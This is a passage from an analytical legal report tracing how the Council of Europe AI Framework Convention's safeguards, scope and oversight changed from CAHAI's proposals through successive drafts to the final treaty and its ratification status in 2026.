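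The other safeguards depend on notice. Under the zero draft, a welfare office that used an AI score to refuse a woman's claim would have had to tell her that AI was involved and, where appropriate, explain the decision in plain language. The Council of Europe's revised zero draft required the office to record its use of the system but to tell her only "where appropriate", and the final treaty kept this qualification. Article 14 of the treaty requires the information to be sufficient for affected people to contest the decision, but this helps only those who receive it. A woman who gets an ordinary refusal letter has no reason to ask about a score. The explanatory report recognises that people may never become aware of such effects on their rights, which makes the qualification harder to defend.

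People's right to know that they are dealing with a machine lasted longer. It was in both of Schneider's early drafts and in the consolidated working draft, which added an exception for when this was obvious. The second-reading draft replaced the right with a duty on states to ensure notification. The final Article 15 requires states only to "seek to ensure" notification "as appropriate for the context". According to the explanatory report, chatbots on government websites would probably trigger this duty, while some uses in law enforcement would not. If the woman had applied through a chatbot, the office should have told her it was one. The clause does not help her with the score, because she never interacted with the program that produced it.

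The right to human review is the most important loss. CAHAI had asked for a "mandatory right to human review" in the public sector. Schneider initially extended the right to decisions by companies, but limited it to those that AI took or "substantially" informed. His zero draft covered decisions affecting people's "legal rights and interests" as well as their human rights. The revised version referred only to human rights and fundamental freedoms. This matters for the woman because a benefit under a national statute is plainly a legal interest, but refusing it does not always raise a human rights issue.

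The consolidated working draft of July 2023 dropped the right and instead provided for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in accordance with applicable law. This wording, like the draft's clause on bans, was Schneider's own proposal, and the committee had not yet discussed it. The December text began the article by recognising the importance of human review, or alternatively of oversight, but the negotiators removed this in the final reading. The explanatory report still gives human review as an example of what effective guarantees should include, and says that those responsible for oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

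The option of dealing with a human disappeared from the drafts between July and December 2023. It had always been weaker there than in CAHAI's paper, because states had to provide it only where appropriate.

CAHAI wanted a right to an effective remedy against any AI-informed decision that affected someone's legal rights or other significant interests. Article 14 of the convention covers only violations of human rights, and requires a remedy only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's international obligations, which adds little to existing law. The duties to document systems and pass information to authorised bodies add more, because a court or ombudsman may be able to obtain records that the person affected cannot. That person must also have an effective possibility of complaining to a competent authority. This requirement first appeared in brackets in December 2023 and became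 a firm duty in the final text.

How much a welfare claimant can rely on the convention's duties depends on her government. Each Party assesses whether an AI system has a "significant" effect on human rights and defines when it has "substantially informed" a decision. The explanatory report supports her case by listing the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. But a welfare office could still argue that the system's score was only one factor among many.

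### Liability, whistle-blowers and oversight

If the woman wins, she may want compensation. CAHAI thought national law would generally decide who was liable, and proposed only to examine whether the Parties needed a common basic approach. This was cautious, given the support for a special liability regime in its consultation. The zero draft called for a continuous chain of "accountability, responsibility and legal liability" for unlawful harm, and the revised version kept all three terms in the title and text of an article.

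The July 2023 draft no longer contained the term "legal liability". Article 9 of the final treaty requires states to ensure accountability and responsibility when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whereas the July draft covered only violations of human rights. States can choose how to meet this requirement, and the explanatory report mentions civil and criminal liability as possible means. The deletion matters less than it may seem, because no draft had specified whether the welfare office or the software supplier should pay, or who had to prove what. CAHAI itself had not firmly requested a general requirement of liability.

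Whistle-blower protection is a clearer loss. CAHAI recommended a provision to protect people who disclose dangers from AI systems, within legitimate legal limits on disclosure. Neither of Schneider's early drafts included one, nor did the consolidated working draft. A short article appeared in brackets in December 2023, but the negotiators dropped it in the final reading. The explanatory report describes protecting internal whistle-blowers from retaliation as "one option, in some cases". An engineer at the supplier may know that a program marks down people with irregular incomes, which an applicant cannot see. Giving inspectors access to records is a poor substitute for an engineer who can report this, because inspectors first need a reason to look.

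The convention kept much of what CAHAI proposed on supervision. CAHAI wanted negotiators to consider provisions on national supervisory authorities with defined powers, expertise, independence and adequate resources. The zero draft and its revision both required such authorities, mainly to supervise compliance with the rules on risk assessment. From July 2023 the text referred to "effective mechanisms", so a state no longer needs a dedicated authority. But Article 26 requires these mechanisms to oversee compliance with all the treaty's obligations, to be independent and impartial, and to have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government could assign the task to an existing data protection authority or human rights institution that met these conditions.

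A bracketed passage in the December draft would have let people complain to the oversight mechanism, where appropriate. The final text refers instead to "competent authorities", which may include that mechanism but need not. A government could therefore assign complaints to a body without the guarantees of independence in Article 26.

At the international level, CAHAI asked for a committee of the Parties to support implementation, and the treaty creates one, the Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, but it has no power to decide the woman's case.

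### Sustainability, sandboxes and public debate

CAHAI made only a vague request that sustainability be "considered in a suitable manner". Schneider's zero draft turned this into a duty to ground AI research, development and use in "sustainability and solidarity" and the need to protect the environment. The revised draft replaced this with a duty to preserve public health and the environment. By July 2023 no separate article remained, although risks to the environment were still among those for states to consider.

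An article on preserving health returned in December, with "and the environment" in brackets, but was dropped in the final reading. The rules on risk management also lost their reference to the environment. The preamble still mentions it, environmental implications are still among those that public debate is to consider, and the explanatory report says risk assessments can take the environment into account. CAHAI's wording was so modest that it is hard to say the treaty contradicts its advice, but none of the duties in the early drafts remain.

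Regulatory sandboxes are controlled settings in which developers can test systems under a regulator's supervision. CAHAI wanted a provision encouraging states to set them up, in line with data protection standards. Schneider's first three drafts required states to make them available or provide for them. Under Article 13, each Party is instead "called upon to enable, as appropriate," such environments, while avoiding adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is roughly as strong as CAHAI's recommendation, but it omits the explicit reference to data protection standards. The explanatory report also suggests alternatives, such as letters in which regulators explain how they will treat a new use of AI.

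CAHAI's proposal on public debate, modelled on Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, also survived. It called for states to promote evidence-based deliberation open to all. From the zero draft onwards, the text required states to "strive to ensure" public discussion and consultation on fundamental questions about AI. Article 19 is slightly looser, requiring them to "seek to ensure" that such discussion duly considers important questions, "as appropriate". The negotiators dropped a bracketed duty in the December draft to take the results into account when making policy. A government that holds a citizens' jury, one of the methods the explanatory report suggests, therefore has no duty under Article 19 to consider its verdict.

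### Rights or principles?

The treaty's statement of purpose changed along with these provisions. In January 2023 it referred to "principles, rules and rights", and in July to "principles and obligations". Schneider explained the reasoning in his Luxembourg talk of November 2024. The treaty was meant to ensure that existing levels of protection also applied to the development and use of AI, without creating new substantive rights or weakening existing rights and protections in any country. The explanatory report goes further and rules out any intention to create new human rights or new "human rights obligations".

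Civil society groups had already objected to this direction. On 4 July 2023, three days before the date of the consolidated working draft, eleven organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, issued *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023). They wanted internationally established rights written "as Rights and not as 'Principles'". Otherwise, they argued, states could treat them as mere guidelines and interpret them according to national law. They also asked that international human rights law take precedence over national law, that states not restrict redress and procedural rights, and that independent bodies oversee the treaty nationally and at the Council of Europe. They sent the demands to Schneider and the secretariat, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

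The two positions are closer than they sound. The signatories were defending rights that other treaties already guaranteed, and Schneider did not propose to remove any. Article 21 provides that nothing in the treaty limits existing human rights, so people keep their existing claims. There is also a good reason not to restate those rights. CAHAI had warned against duplicating or fragmenting human rights law, and a second treaty that defined privacy slightly differently could give governments new grounds for argument. The principles are also binding, since each Party "shall" implement them.

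The signatories were right to worry about how much freedom states would have. Article 6 lets each Party implement the principles in a way appropriate to its legal system, and the explanatory report accepts administrative measures, interpretative guidance and even non-binding measures as compliance. A ministry might meet some of its duties by sending a circular to welfare offices. The explanatory report does address the concern about national law by stating that references to it should count only where it protects human rights better than international law does. This limit would be more reassuring if it were in the treaty itself.

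The demand about restrictions concerned a clause in the revised zero draft that allowed states to restrict its safeguards in pursuit of a legitimate public interest. Three days after the statement, that clause was gone, but so was the right to human review, one of the safeguards it would have limited.

Schneider's stated purpose does not explain why the right to human review had to be dropped. He ruled out new *substantive* rights, but human review is procedural, and his own first two drafts included it under procedural safeguards. Extending existing protection to AI also does not close the gap that CAHAI had found. The word "solely" in Convention 108+ may still exclude the woman, because an official signed her refusal. If that official merely followed the score, she needs someone else to look at her case, and neither Article 21 nor the rest of the treaty clearly entitles her to that.

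In the same talk, Schneider listed remedies, and what they should require from "AI actors" (the organisations that build and use AI systems), among the difficult issues in the negotiations. Concern about the burden on authorities and companies may therefore explain the loss of human review better than any objection to new rights, although the published drafts do not show which governments opposed such review.

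## Who is bound: companies, security agencies and states outside Europe

A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with an AI program is a private company, not a public authority like the police force or welfare office in the earlier examples. Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope, determines whether the treaty protects those applicants. Governments still disagreed about most of that article when the final round of negotiations began.

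In the Council of Europe's Possible Elements, CAHAI wanted the treaty to cover "all types of organisations, including public and private actors alike", with some extra safeguards for the public sector. It excluded national defence, because the organisation's Statute does, but left open whether to cover national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses. It also wanted states outside Europe to be able to join if they shared the Council of Europe's standards. This put the coverage of private actors at risk, because some of the states that CAI hoped to attract would not accept binding rules for companies.

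| | Possible Elements | Zero draft | Second-reading draft | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Covered | Covered | Three rival options | Each Party chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | Left open | Covered, but states may restrict procedural safeguards | Four rival wordings | A Party need not apply the treaty |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
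| Research and development | Free within limits, with bans possible | Covered | Rival options | Mostly excluded until a system is available for use |

### Opting in or opting out

Schneider's zero draft followed CAHAI closely on companies. In a note on CAI's September 2022 meeting, ICC Sweden told businesses that the International Chamber of Commerce would especially watch how far the treaty applied to the private sector and how it related to the AI Act, the regulation the European Union was then negotiating. The two questions turned out to be closely connected.

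The second-reading draft of December 2023 offered three options for whom the treaty would cover. Option A covered everyone under one rule. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" on other companies. Option C covered everyone but let states address the risks from companies "progressively".

*AI regulation: is the Swiss negotiator a US stooge?* (SWI swissinfo.ch, 2024) reports that by early 2024 the delegations were arguing about two models. Under the opt-out model, the treaty would cover the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt its companies for a time, with a review after a few years. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would bind states only in the public sector, and governments would merely "seek to ensure" adequate measures for companies. Only the opt-out model would have required a government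 to say openly that it was exempting its companies.

The United States insisted on opt-in. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, traces this to domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could accept rules only for companies working on behalf of public agencies, because existing law already provided for that. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, and SWI reports that the Swiss delegation also favoured opt-in.

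Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom argued that such conventions traditionally protect people against the state, not against private individuals. This argument is weak, because the Council of Europe's own Budapest Convention requires states to punish hacking and computer fraud, whoever commits them. The explanatory report to the AI treaty also describes a duty on states to "respect, protect, and fulfil" human rights, which goes beyond not violating them. The American argument from domestic law is better, since a government can hardly promise rules that its legislature has not agreed to. But it is a reason for the United States to claim the exemption that the opt-out model offered, not for every other state to start from a lower level.

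American industry groups also wrote an open letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, recommending "against the inclusion of binding standards for private industry", which they said would endanger American leadership in AI. The companies taking part in CAI, which included Meta, Microsoft and IBM, were much quieter. Hoxtell found that they expected little trouble from the treaty, because American companies did not think it would lead to new rules for them and companies based in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the draft of July 2023.

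More than 90 civil society organisations and academics signed an open letter demanding that the treaty cover both the public and private sectors. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had followed the negotiations from the start, told SWI that private companies posed the greatest threat in AI. Karsten Donnay, a political scientist at the University of Zurich who signed the letter, said, "We either include everyone or no one."

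The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, sided with them on this point, though it had less at stake because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and several member states, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation more important than an ambitious text. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said on a panel in June 2024 that the 27 EU states would have "no problems" with the private sector and that the difficulty lay with countries outside the Union. Schneider, who was moderating, remarked that applying all the EU's digital laws looked like "a little bit of a struggle". Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) transcribes the panel.

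### The compromise and a rejected job applicant

Article 3 of the Framework Convention requires each Party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activities, each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the Party must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

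Hoxtell describes this as a victory for opt-in, and the United States got what it needed to sign. But Hoxtell goes too far in writing that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. "Shall address" is firmer than "seek to ensure". Every Party also has to name the route it is taking, as the Commission had argued it should, so neither applies by default.

Suppose the supermarket chain uses its program in both Norway and Ukraine, and that both countries have ratified the treaty, which neither has yet done. The program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history, including women who stopped work to look after children, and the chain rejects one such woman in each country. According to the two countries' declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, whereas Ukraine will take other appropriate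 measures.

In Norway, the government would have to ensure that someone assessed this risk and took measures against it. If the program could significantly affect human rights, the duties on documentation, information and complaints would apply too. The explanatory report lists recruitment, like welfare benefits, among the potentially harmful uses. Ukraine could pass an equally strict law, but voluntary measures are acceptable here too. If Ukraine chose a voluntary code for employers and the chain ignored it, the Ukrainian applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against sex discrimination. Ukraine could not use this choice to reduce its existing human rights obligations. If a ministry in either country hired a recruitment firm to run the same program, that country would have to apply the whole treaty to it.

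The declarations were supposed to show such differences. Ukraine's does so only partly, because it repeats the treaty's wording about appropriate measures without naming any.

The Parliamentary Assembly, whose opinion the Council of Europe needs before it can adopt a treaty, approved the draft unanimously in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. But it regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. The Assembly called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it, according to Digital Watch.

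Wolfgang Benedek, a law professor at the University of Graz, asked the June 2024 panel what a binding treaty added if states could leave companies to regulate themselves. David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, answered that "a half loaf is better than no loaf", and that states could add protocols later. Hernández Ramos agreed. This is a fair defence of signing the treaty, but it does not really answer Benedek's question. If a state chooses other measures, the treaty still requires it to address the risks from companies, but specifies very little about how.

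### One definition instead of six

CAHAI had asked for at least six definitions: AI system, lifecycle, AI provider, AI user, AI subject and unlawful harm. The zero draft defined all but unlawful harm. In the hiring case, the firm that developed the program would have been the provider, the supermarket chain the user and the applicant the subject. The draft used these terms to assign tasks. For example, the provider, the user or both would have had to offer the applicant an explanation where appropriate.

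By December 2023 only the definition of "artificial intelligence system" remained. The final treaty refers to "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems and leaves each state to divide responsibility between developer and employer. This has some merit, because an employer that buys a model and adapts it with its own data is partly a developer too, and fixed roles might fit such cases badly. But the definition of an AI subject served a different purpose, which was to identify the people the safeguards were for, and it was not limited to those whose human rights were affected.

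The treaty does not define "lifecycle" either, although the word appears throughout. The explanatory report gives eight examples of lifecycle activities, from planning and design to retirement. According to the report, the drafters left the list open because the activities vary with the technology and change over time.

The definition that survived in the convention comes from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. This follows CAHAI's advice that definitions be compatible with those in other instruments. Hoxtell reports that companies wanted the same.

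### Security, defence and research

Defence caused little difficulty, and the final text uses the language of the Council of Europe's Statute. National security was harder to settle. Schneider's zero draft did not exempt it, but allowed a state to restrict the procedural safeguards on national security grounds if the restriction was made by law and was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". An intelligence service would therefore have remained bound by the treaty's other duties.

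The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, but the EU did not. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials expected the treaty to become a global standard. If it covered national security, a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. The Commission could not agree because EU governments regarded national security as their own responsibility and had given it no mandate to include the subject. Those governments had insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way.

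Article 3 provides that a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell counts this condition as a success for civil society. The second-reading draft suggests the success was smaller, because all four of its wordings already mentioned international human rights law, and three of them allowed the exception only "if" the activities complied with it. Those three also referred to "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits "essential". "With the understanding that" is weaker than "if", because it leaves room to argue that a breach of human rights law does not end the exemption.

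The explanatory report softens the national security exemption somewhat. It states that security measures which interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, as far as existing obligations require, be necessary and proportionate. It also settles CAHAI's question about dual use by making coverage depend on the purpose of the activity. The treaty would cover the cameras in the railway station when the police used them to find pickpockets, but might not when an intelligence service used them to look for foreign agents. It covers ordinary policing, including policing against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. However, the report does not define those interests, and a government will usually be the first to decide whether they are at stake.

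CAHAI had proposed that research be free within human rights limits, and the zero draft expressly covered research. Civil society groups wanted obligations throughout the AI lifecycle, and some called for compulsory impact assessments at the design stage. Governments feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation. The final convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

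Under the exemption for research and development, a firm could train a hiring program on old CVs without coming under most of the treaty. It would lose the exemption if it tested the program on real applicants whose chances depended on the result. According to the explanatory report, systems that have been made available for use should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". For many systems, the exemption therefore delays scrutiny more than it prevents it, though a harmful system that is never released may escape scrutiny altogether.

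### The closed drafting group and the chair's neutrality

Only governments and the European Commission took part in the group that drafted the text. Civil society organisations, academics and companies could comment on drafts and propose amendments in plenary meetings. Rotenberg called their exclusion from the drafting group a "red flag". Schneider defended it, telling SWI that delegates "need an environment they feel comfortable in" to compromise and then convince their governments that they fought hard enough.

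Hoxtell reports two further reasons that officials gave, speed and the leaking of governments' positions. The group's documents were confidential, so observers could not show them to their members, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Some had to repeat their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments noted them. Officials nevertheless told Hoxtell that civil society had influenced the treaty, particularly the explanatory report.

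Hoxtell considers that the closed group went against CAI's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. Digital Watch quotes looser wording, under which CAI was to contribute to such participation "where relevant". Private sessions among governments do not clearly breach that wording, although participation was arguably most relevant while the text was being drafted.

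Unnamed sources told the news outlet Euractiv, which SWI quotes, that Schneider and the secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations" and had promoted the arguments of the United States and other observer states while setting aside opposing ones. Schneider called this unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their position. He said he had acted as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion, and that when in doubt he would include a proposed amendment even if he was sure it would fail.

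The record partly supports each side. His first draft covered companies and did not exempt national security, so he did not start from the American position on companies, and the United States later lost the argument about security. But he did more than moderate the debate over whom the treaty was for. At the panel in June 2024, he recalled "hard fights" over whether to write a European convention or a global one, and said that he and the secretariat had been "convinced" that a global reach was important. This gave the observer states leverage, because success was now measured partly by their willingness to sign. Anonymous complaints do not prove that he deliberately favoured those states, but he understates his role when he describes himself as a mere service provider.

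### Was a global treaty part of the mandate?

Schneider told SWI that the Council of Europe had commissioned him to take a global approach, and that other countries would not sign a convention made only for Europe. SWI objected that CAI's instructions did not require as many signatures as possible, and it was right about the wording. Under the terms of reference, CAI was to hold an inclusive consultation, including with international partners, "to ensure a global view of the subject", which it could have done while still writing a treaty for Europe.

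Schneider's account of the treaty's global aim has better support. In paragraph 7 of the Possible Elements, CAHAI argued that opening the treaty to states outside the region would increase its impact and give companies and researchers a level playing field, and it pointed to the Budapest Convention, which then had 66 Parties. The Committee of Ministers also decided to admit interested non-European states to the negotiations, and eleven took part, including Argentina and Uruguay. The global aim therefore did not originate with the United States.

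CAHAI thought the Council of Europe's standards were "sufficiently universal" to make wider membership realistic, and it did not suggest narrowing the convention's scope to achieve this. When wider membership conflicted with rules for companies, CAI had to choose between them, and CAHAI had not instructed it to put membership first.

### Signatures and ratifications by December 2026

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch treaty database still listed 21 in late October: fifteen Council of Europe member states, the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, but no EU country has signed in its own name, so this is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.

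Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act.

The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count towards those three. Once the treaty has the required ratifications, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if the missing ratifications all arrived before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

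The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but ratification would require a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Hoxtell judged ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which had also favoured opt-in, have signed without ratifying, and the database shows no declaration on private actors from any of the five. The governments that wanted the concession on companies have so far signed the treaty but made no binding commitments. Any of them may still ratify and choose to apply the treaty fully to companies.

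CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and another Council of Europe committee, CDNET, replaced it. Shortly before then, Hoxtell described plans for a standing committee that would follow developments in AI, make recommendations to the Conference of the Parties and reopen negotiations if the treaty needed adapting. Observers already admitted to CAI were to keep their status, but it was unclear how civil society and companies would take part. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, so the planned work of promoting the treaty and training officials to use HUDERIA matters more for now.
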